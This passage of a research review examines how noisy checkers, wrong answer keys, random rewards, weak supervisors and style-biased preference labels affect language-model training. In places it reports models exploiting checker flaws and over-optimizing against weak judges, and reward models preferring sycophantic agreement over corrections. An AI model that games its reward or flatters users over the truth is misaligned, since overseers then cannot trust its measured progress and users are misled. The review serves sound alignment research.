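Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with tests, then flipped some of the results at random to produce a chosen $J$. They used groups of eight answers, trained for 1,410 steps and ran each condition five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems.

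| $J$ | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers refused | Problems solved after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction of the effect changed at $J = 0$, as predicted, and the gains were in correctness. But the results include no condition with $J$ between 0 and 0.3, so they don't directly test a judge with 55% accuracy. If the gain shrinks in proportion to $J$, such a judge would have added about one point in the same number of steps, which would be hard to distinguish from the 0.6 points at $J = 0$.

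The model collapsed at −0.1 much faster than it improved at 0.3, and the formula alone doesn't explain the difference. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model weakened, it wrote longer answers that ran past the length limit. The software gave those answers no reward, even if they were on the way to being correct, which would have lowered $J$ further.

False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$. The formula partly explains this. While 13% of answers are right, $\sigma$ is 0.19 if the checker makes only false negatives and 0.44 if it makes only false positives, so the average push is more than twice as strong with false negatives. With groups of eight, much of that advantage disappears because most groups get no reward. Rad and colleagues instead connect the result to their theory of late training, but that theory predicts faster progress without false negatives,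 the opposite of what they found.

The paper's "rate, not fate" claim is that when $J$ is positive, noise makes the model take longer to reach its final accuracy but doesn't lower that accuracy. The experiment was too short to confirm this, as the researchers acknowledge. It also left out the penalty that RLHF normally includes for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, their equations predict that the model settles where the reward's push balances the penalty's pull back toward the starting model. A weaker push then means a lower final accuracy, however long training lasts.

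### How much random error other models tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the larger Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. Its average score stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. They caution that the confidence intervals allow for larger losses and that the results do not establish a safe noise rate.

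Their noise flipped all the rewards in a group of answers together. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that flipping only 10% of rewards individually lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points in related work. One likely reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward, so flipping all the rewards in a group of right answers has no effect. If each reward has its own 10% chance of flipping, 57% of such groups will contain at least one flip, and GRPO will then usually reinforce some right answers over others at random.

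The starting model matters too. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) inverted the rewards on 40% of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still went from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and clean rewards took it to 76%. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, collapsed when 30% of rewards were inverted, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another study in the review, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a penalty and no clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

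### Training on wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenge the idea that RLVR tolerates bad data. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with an answer key made up of the model's own supposedly wrong answers. When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize the same answer in a different form.

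They then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem, and used a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to find matches. This removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers. A manual review of 100 of the judge's decisions found no errors, but 16.4% may be a low estimate, because the first look found that eight of 20 supposedly wrong answers were valid.

The model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answer keys, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the model trained on clean data, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on the AMC and AIME competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. It still beat the untrained model on the first attempt, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when both had several attempts at each problem. Training on wrong keys made the model more consistent but narrowed the range of problems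 it could solve.

Zhu and Kang also tried methods designed for unreliable rewards. With half the keys wrong, these methods all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. One was a version of the classical noise correction, which fell short even when they gave it the true noise rate.

Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for teaching models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. Training went through each version ten times, so the models trained on the original examples could learn from the same mistakes ten times.

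### How both results can hold

A wrong answer key gives its question a $J$ of zero or below. Suppose the right answer is 15 but the key lists 12. The checker never rewards 15, so the true-positive rate is 0 and $J$ is minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that are 12. If the model gives 15 in 30% of its attempts, 12 in 40% and something else in the rest, the false-positive rate is $0.4/0.7 = 57\%$ and $J$ is −0.57. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, training on this question pushes the model towards 12.

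When random flips leave the judge with a $J$ of 0.10, she may reward 12 on a given attempt, but over hundreds of attempts she rewards 15 more often. With the wrong key, 12 earns the reward every time, so more attempts only make the model more likely to answer 12.

Answer keys made from a model's own mistakes are particularly harmful because they reward answers the model already tends to produce. Zhu and Kang found that the average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong keys than with clean ones. The model's answers became less varied and 5 to 24% shorter because training put less pressure on it to find other solutions.

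Training with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. By the argument above, random keys should do less harm, since the model would rarely match them and most groups would earn no reward. The rare matches may have had an outsized effect. In Zhu and Kang's groups of 16, a single rewarded answer gets an advantage of 3.9, so a lucky guess strongly reinforces whatever reasoning preceded it.

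At moderate noise rates, the two sides' results are closer than their titles suggest. Scores fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B lost about four points when 40% of questions had inverted rewards. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but in both cases the models still learned skills from the correctly rewarded questions that carried over to the rest.

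A human judge who misunderstands a topic resembles a bad answer key, because she will reward the same misconception whenever it appears.

### When the checker's errors change

$J$ also depends on the answers that the model produces, which change during training. For example, a checker might accept every right answer and also any wrong answer that contains the word "python". If 2% of wrong answers contain it, $J$ is 0.98. If all of them come to contain it during training, $J$ falls to 0 even though the checker is the same.

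Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues with this flaw. Accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, versus 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When answers that opened with "Certainly" got the undeserved reward, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A low error rate at the start of training therefore offers little protection if the model can learn to cause the error.

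A related problem arises when a model produces its own answer key, as in one method that treats the model's most common answer as correct. In one case that Gupta and Joshi report, only 37% of these keys were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were right, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong key and so got no reward. But the keys can get worse as training continues. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy first improved, then fell sharply after the keys had become steadily less accurate. Leaving out the wrong keys stabilized training, which is good evidence that they caused the fall.

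Real checkers that make errors can still be useful. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained a model to do tasks on a computer desktop. A vision model judged success from the final screenshot. The researchers measured its error rates on separate tasks, then subtracted the false-positive rate from each reward and divided the result by $J$. Average success rates were 12.6 points higher than the untrained agent's and 5.1 points higher than with uncorrected rewards.

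It is less clear why the correction helped. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so some of the gain may have come from larger updates. It would have no effect in GRPO if applied before the advantages are calculated, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the shift and rescaling.

### Gains from a coin toss

The wrong answers that Zhu and Kang cleaned came from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with almost any reward. Shao, Li and colleagues trained the model with five different rewards, from a starting accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500.

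| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching an answer believed to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Zhu and Kang found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct, which helps explain the third row but not the fourth. A coin toss has a $J$ of 0 by construction. Rad and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with $J$ at 0, but on programming, and it gained only 0.6 points. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random rewards.

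Shao and colleagues suggest that training made Qwen2.5-Math rely more on a habit it had already learned, which was to solve problems by writing Python code without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers did this, and 60.9% of them were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training, more than 90% contained code. But this shift can't explain the whole gain. If each kind of answer stayed as accurate as before, going from 65% to 90% would add about eight points, and even going to 100% would add less than 12. The model must also have improved in some other way, perhaps by presenting its answers in a form that the checker could read.

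Clipping may be why training with random rewards favours a model's existing habits. If clipping limits each change to 20%, one update can raise a token's probability from 60% to 72%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Random rewards both raise and lower probabilities, but the limit restricts more of the increases for rare tokens than for common ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to write. Shao and colleagues give this explanation in the 2026 revision of their paper.

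In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the clipping bias is too small to guide learning, although it does make the model's answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in some Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen reasoning model, which weakens the claim that the effect is specific to Qwen2.5-Math. But they also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement and sometimes a decline.

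Memorization is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had seen common test problems during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results also fit this explanation. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models, the weak and random rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

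Memorization is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The result depended on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Two starting models also changed by different amounts when trained on the same answers with the same rewards. The mechanism is still disputed, but Shao and colleagues now say that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

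### The control run that weak feedback needs

An improvement after training on weak feedback therefore doesn't by itself show that the feedback taught the model anything. Suppose marks from a judge with 55% accuracy raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 22 points. Rewards assigned by coin toss have raised the same score by 21.4 points, so the judge's knowledge may have contributed less than one point.

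To find out how much of a gain comes from the feedback, a study should repeat the training with random rewards, keeping the model, prompts and number of steps the same. A second control should reward only the format, to measure how much the model gains just by answering in the expected form. Neither control can replace the other. On MATH-500, a study with only the format control would have credited the feedback with 7.6 points that random rewards also produce.

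Gupta and Joshi recommend both controls. They also recommend using tests newer than the model and training models from more than one family. A second family matters because 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used Qwen, and some Qwen models improve even with random rewards.

In preference training, the equivalent of random rewards is labels chosen by coin toss. Gao and colleagues included this control. Their T5 model got worse when half the labels were wrong, so its gain at 45% noise must have come from the labels. Rad and colleagues' run at $J = 0$ is the same kind of control for programming. With a judge that is right only 55% of the time, the real run and the control may differ by only a point or so, and a single run of each would not be enough to measure the difference.

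## Learning from judges who know less than the model

A model can become more accurate than the judge who trains it if her mistakes are random. If she keeps making the same mistakes because she doesn't understand the subject, the model can surpass her only by using something besides her labels, most obviously what it learned in pretraining. Her labels on chemistry answers, for example, don't need to teach the model chemistry, but they do need to indicate often enough that she wants correct answers. Otherwise, the model may learn to predict her judgments, including her mistakes.

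### A small model supervises a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human judge. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves. They first trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on the small model's labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

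$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

In a side experiment on recognizing objects in photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The best student, a newer model pretrained on images without labels, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 42%. The researchers trained only a single linear layer on top of the student's features, so the gain over AlexNet came from features the student already had.

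The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, such as common-sense reasoning, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the PGR was about 25%. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised it to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the student recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors and more than 40% when the two models were close in size. On the preference data used for ChatGPT's reward models, the student usually recovered only about 10%.

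Students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so they must have shared some of its mistakes. On the preference data, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to imitate, because language models are trained on human writing and much less on predicting the mistakes of small models.

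The students also had trouble with questions much harder than their training examples. Models trained on correct answers to easy chess puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. A judge who labels only the questions she understands may therefore do little to improve the model on the questions where she most needs its help.

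### Why preference data gave weaker results

Burns and colleagues left this question open, but some of their results help narrow it down. Stopping each run at its best point, which requires correct labels, raised the PGR on preference data by only about five percentage points, so overtraining explains little of the shortfall. The PGR rose by 10 to 20 points when they trained the student to reproduce the dataset's conversations, including the bad answers, before using any preference labels. Combining this with ideal stopping brought the PGR to 30 to 40%. The ability to judge chatbot answers was probably harder to draw out of a raw pretrained model than common sense was.

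Random mistakes in the human test labels can't explain the low PGR. They shrink every difference between models by the same factor, and PGR is a ratio of two such differences, so the factor cancels out.

Averaging over many labels doesn't remove tastes that the labellers share. Pretraining can teach a model whether a claim is true, but not how much formatting OpenAI's labellers liked. The ceiling model could learn such tastes directly from human labels, while the student had only a small supervisor's rough version of them. If the student's poor grasp of these tastes partly explains the PGR of 10%, it may have judged substance better than that figure suggests.

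Later work has kept the design but clarified its limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds in which the student is limited mainly by the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and it advises against training for too long. For regression, it proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the three models and the performance gap recovered (PGR). *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the design to reward models and cautions that gains on familiar data may not hold when preferences change.

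### Labels from a very small model

In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) made a larger change by testing the answers that a student writes instead of how well it predicts labels. They split 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset in half. OPT-125M, a Meta model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, learned from the human labels on one half, then labelled the other.

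Tao and Li then trained two copies of a larger model on the second half, one with OPT-125M's labels and one with the human labels. They first trained each copy to imitate the chosen answers, then applied DPO. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the results.

Labels from the small model OPT-125M were probably about as good as human labels for training students, even though OPT-125M agreed with people on only 60.6% of the pairs. A student with 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.63 with human labels, and six other students also scored slightly higher with OPT-125M's. Over five random splits of the data, the 1.3-billion-parameter student averaged 4.81 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.67 with human labels, a gap that could easily arise by chance given the reported variances. GPT-4 also rated the two kinds of student about equal on 100 prompts.

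| Labels used to train OPT-1.3B | Agreement with human labels | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human, with random flips | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| OPT-125M, only pairs where it agreed with people | 100% | 4.78 |
| OPT-125M, only pairs where it disagreed | 0% | 4.01 |
| Human, all reversed, on a random subset | 0% | 1.53 |

OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels 60.6% of the time, as would human labels with 39.4% flipped at random. But training on OPT-125M's labels produced a much better model than training on the flipped ones, partly because the human labels weren't always right. Where OPT-125M and the humans disagreed, the gold reward model preferred OPT-125M's choice 44.3% of the time. By that standard, the human labels were only about 4.5 percentage points more accurate across the whole dataset, since $0.394 \times (0.557 - 0.443) = 0.045$.

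The disagreements were also mostly over pairs of answers with similar scores. When OPT-125M and the human judge agreed, the chosen answer scored 2.27 points above the rejected one on average. When they disagreed, OPT-125M's choice scored 0.36 points below the human's. GPT-4's answers also varied more on the disputed pairs when Tao and Li asked it the same question ten times.

Training on the disputed pairs alone raised the student's score from about 2.2 to 4.01, but this doesn't show that OPT-125M's preferences on those pairs were useful. The student had also learned to imitate the chosen answers, and imitating even mediocre conversations can improve a raw pretrained model. By the gold standard, the labels on these pairs slightly favored the worse answers on average.

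A tiny model can match the people who labelled its training data because it has learned from many of them. OPT-125M learned from about 50,000 human labels, and fitting one model to all of them averages out individual mistakes, though not shared biases. The method therefore still needs human labels, but far fewer may be enough. When people labelled only a sixteenth of the data, the student scored 4.31, compared with 4.37 for one trained on human labels.

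The gold reward is also a weak measure of substance. In one disputed pair, the answers were about why body weight affects alcohol tolerance. OPT-125M chose the one that said heavier people may tolerate alcohol less, while the human judge chose the one that said the body stores alcohol as fat. Neither explanation is correct, but their gold reward scores were 8.05 and 6.66, well above the trained student's average.

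The larger students can't have learned many facts from OPT-125M, which only chose between existing answers. More likely, they learned from its labels which of their existing ways of responding was wanted. It is harder to rule out that they also copied OPT-125M's errors. The student's answers were more like those of the human-trained student than those of OPT-125M, but that may only be because OPT-125M is smaller. A test with an answer key would be better evidence.

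### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

OPT-125M compared the answers it labelled, but Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) produced useful labels without comparing answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they paired answers from a small model with answers from an even smaller one and always labelled the larger model's answer as better.

They hypothesize that the quality difference between two answers, or delta, can improve a model even when neither answer is better than the model's own. Preference training would then differ from supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers and so tends to make it worse if they are weak. In a first test, the researchers removed every answer from UltraFeedback that came from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger. Training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the remaining preferred answers lowered its average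 on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

Another experiment used the number of bold headings as the measure of quality. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer, and training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. When DPO instead trained the model to prefer three headings over two, it wrote 81.1 per answer, turning almost every word into a heading. With the preference reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers in each pair had three headings, it wrote 6.1. The labels showed the model whether to write more or fewer headings, but not how many to write. Training could exaggerate any small style preference that judges share in the same way.

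The effect was much smaller for general quality than for headings. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers over those of the weaker 3B model, which raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the weaker model's answers lowered it to 63.2. Some models improve even with random rewards, but here the gain depended on which model's answers it was trained to prefer.

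### Matching a much more expensive recipe

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, a family of openly released models. The original developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts. Many answers came from models with 70 billion parameters or more, and scoring all the answers with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts and started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, before its preference training, but replaced the answers and their scores with pairs of answers from small models.

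| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several models, many far stronger | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge's preferences. The student's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.2 to 36.1 with the best small-model data, which accounts for about a third of the average gain. The other ten benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding and following instructions. Their average rose from 61.7 to 66.1 with either the small-model data or the original data, so the gain did not come only from appealing to a judge.

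The small models were stronger than the student at some things. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, twice the student's 31.2, so its answers may have contained better mathematics than the student could write. The 1.5B model provides cleaner evidence of learning from a weaker model. It scored 66.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the student rose from 76.0 to 79.8 after training on the 1.5B model's answers. The student also improved on MMLU, a broad knowledge test where the 1.5B model scored more than six points lower than the student.

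Labeling the pairs by model size worked about as well as using GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the pairs, and replacing those labels with its own gave an average of 62.9 instead of 63.4. In tests with 21 pairs of Qwen models, the delta strongly predicted the gain until it reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which larger deltas helped little.

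Two pairs of models with a positive delta made the student worse. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. DPO made both the chosen and the rejected answers less probable. Geng and colleagues suggest that this did harm because even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own, so the student unlearned good behaviour.

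### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a list of weights $\theta$ and answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of features. In their setting, a model's error rate is the angle between $\theta$ and the true rule's weights $\theta^*$, divided by 180°. A model at 36° is 80% accurate, one at 54° is 70% and one at 72° is 60%.

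Suppose the student is 80% accurate and learns to prefer the answers of a 70% teacher, $\theta_c$, over those of a 60% teacher, $\theta_r$. When the teachers agree, their answers cancel and the student doesn't change. Averaged over all examples, its weights move in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The cosine of the angle between a model's weights and the true rule gives the component of those weights along the rule. This component is $\cos 54° = 0.588$ for the better teacher and $\cos 72° = 0.309$ for the worse one. The difference is 0.279, so $v$ points partly towards the true rule, even though both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' mistakes.

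Training initially helps if the useful part outweighs any mistakes that reinforce the student's own. With $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ for the cosines of the two teachers and the student, the condition is

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0,$$

where $s$ measures how far the mistakes in $v$ point the same way as the student's. The first term here is $0.279 \times 0.345 = 0.096$. In a model with many features, unrelated mistakes rarely line up, so $s$ is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 features, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

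The size of the improvement depends on how similar the teachers' mistakes are. If all three models' mistakes are unrelated, stopping at the best point along $v$ raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only 80.2%, and moving about twice that far removes the gain. If the teachers' mistakes all point in one direction, unrelated to the student's, most of them cancel in the subtraction and the student can reach about 87%.

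This may help explain why pairs of models from the same family work well. The two models probably share many weaknesses, and an error that appears in both answers doesn't affect the choice between them. But a bias in the judges, such as favouring longer answers, affects every pair in which the lengths differ.

The theory shows that a student can become more accurate than both its teachers and its earlier self, but it doesn't establish where Tülu's improvement came from. After training on the Qwen 3B pairs, Tülu scored 42.6 on MATH and 83.4 on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat model built on the same base model, scored 43.0 and 83.7. Other training had already brought that base model to about the same level, which fits the idea that the pairs brought out existing ability. The model with 81 headings, on the other hand, had learned the preference in the labels and exaggerated it.

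### When expert judgement is scarce

For some tasks, an expert can judge an answer well but can't read the hundred thousand answers that reinforcement learning may need. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) left most of the scoring to a weak judge made from the same model they were training, and corrected that judge using an expert's written criticism.

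Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. Larger Claude models stood in for human experts, and each wrote a detailed assessment of an answer before scoring it. As a benchmark for full supervision, Ye and Benton trained the two models directly on these expert scores. The models' scores rose by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured how much of each gain they could recover with fewer expert judgements.

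In one version, a language model turned the expert's criticisms into rubrics, written marking instructions for the weak judge. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 rubrics at a time, kept the three whose scores best matched the expert's, and trained with GRPO for 50 steps. The expert then scored about 100 new answers. Training continued unless the average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation, which meant the model being trained was over-optimizing. In that case, the researchers stopped to collect new criticism and rewrite the rubrics.

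In the other version, they fine-tuned the weak judge to reproduce the expert's assessments and updated it every 250 to 800 steps, without waiting for over-optimization.

| Method | Gain recovered for stories | Gain recovered for research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge without expert criticism | 8% | 39% |
| Weak judge with rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
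| Fine-tuned weak judge | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For research plans, rubrics did no better than the weak judge's original instructions. Even for stories, most of the improvement came before the first rewrite. Fine-tuning worked much better, but even its smallest budget for stories used 3,000 expert assessments at the start and another 1,500 for each update, which is a lot of reading for a human expert.

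Judges learned more from the expert's criticism than from the scores. Ye and Benton also trained a judge to predict only the scores, using as many assessments as in the largest fine-tuning run for stories. The model over-optimized against this judge within 200 steps after every update. A judge that learned from the criticism without seeing the scores did about as well as one that learned from both. This suggests that the reasons for a choice, which an ordinary preference label discards, can be valuable.

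Ye and Benton also give a rule for when a weak judge should help. For a small update with learning rate $\eta$, the change in the expert's average score is roughly

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{weak}}\big],$$

where $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for an answer and $A_{\text{weak}}$ is how far the weak judge scores it above or below the average for the same prompt. Training should therefore help if the two judges' scores are positively correlated on each prompt, much as a right-or-wrong reward helps when Youden's index is positive. In practice, the correlation fell as training continued, and the expert's score sometimes declined while the correlation was still positive.

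This study is better evidence about scarce feedback than about judges who know less than the model, since the experts were stronger than the models they trained. The same expert model supplied both the feedback and the final scores, so a gain of 39 points means that the stories better matched what that model scores highly. Human readers might rate them differently. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they stopped the full-supervision runs by hand because further training made the outputs too similar.

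Haiku recovered 39% of the gain when a copy of itself was the judge and the expert was used only to decide when to stop training. This improvement probably came from abilities Haiku already had, since the judge had learned nothing new from the expert. Qwen recovered only 8% this way and needed the expert's criticism for most of its improvement, though it may have learned what the expert likes more than how to write. Both models also learned to exploit the weak judge's errors, as their over-optimization shows, and Ye and Benton found this difficult to reverse.

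## How style enters preference labels and reward models

Preference labels can track substance only slightly better than chance while tracking style much better than chance. A reward model fitted to such labels learns mostly style.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in each pair of answers, one has better substance and one has better style, and that in half the pairs the same answer is better on both. Judges notice the difference in substance and choose by it in 10% of pairs, choose by style in 40%, and guess in the other 50%.

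When labelers choose by style or guess, they still pick the answer with better substance half the time, so the labels are $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.5 = 55\%$ accurate on substance. By the same reasoning, they are $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.5 = 70\%$ accurate on style. The $(2p-1)^2$ rule gives 0.01 for substance and 0.16 for style, so each label carries 16 times as much information about style as about substance.

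Now fit a Bradley-Terry model that adds a fixed number of points for better substance and another for better style. When one answer is better on both counts, judges choose it in 75% of pairs. When each answer has one advantage, they choose the one with better substance in 35%. The weights that reproduce both figures satisfy

$$w_{\text{substance}} + w_{\text{style}} = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.10, \qquad w_{\text{substance}} - w_{\text{style}} = \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} = -0.62.$$

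This gives substance a weight of 0.24 and style a weight of 0.86, about 3.6 times as much. A million more labels would make these estimates more precise without changing them.

When one answer is better in substance and the other is better presented, a reward model with these weights ranks the better-presented one first. It therefore ranks the answer with better substance first in only half of all pairs, although its training labels did so in 55%. But its weight on substance is still positive, so when two answers are equally well presented, their scores differ only by the 0.24 points for substance, and the model ranks the better answer first every time.

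### What people's choices reward

Human judges respond to many features at once. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the features that predict people's choices in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and empathy, then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from these comparisons. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

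With the others held equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors. Answers that GPT-4 judged truthful were also more likely to be chosen. Sycophancy, the habit of seeking approval at the expense of accuracy, does harm when the user is wrong, because these two features then favor different answers.

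The researchers tested such cases with prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for comments. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. Most of that lead seems to come from the correction being brief, because the reward model usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer. But for the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, since each was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

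Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They probably read good arguments for false claims and couldn't check them. The answers that agreed with the misconceptions didn't flatter the workers, because the workers didn't hold those beliefs themselves.

The Claude 2 reward model selected more truthful answers when Sharma and colleagues added a request for them at the start of the conversation. This shows that the model had learned more about truth than its ordinary scores reflected.

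### What people say they want

People seldom mention style when asked what matters to them in an AI's replies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people said how important various qualities of an AI's replies were to them and then rated 29,347 replies. On average, they rated the importance of helpfulness and factual accuracy at nearly 90 out of 100.

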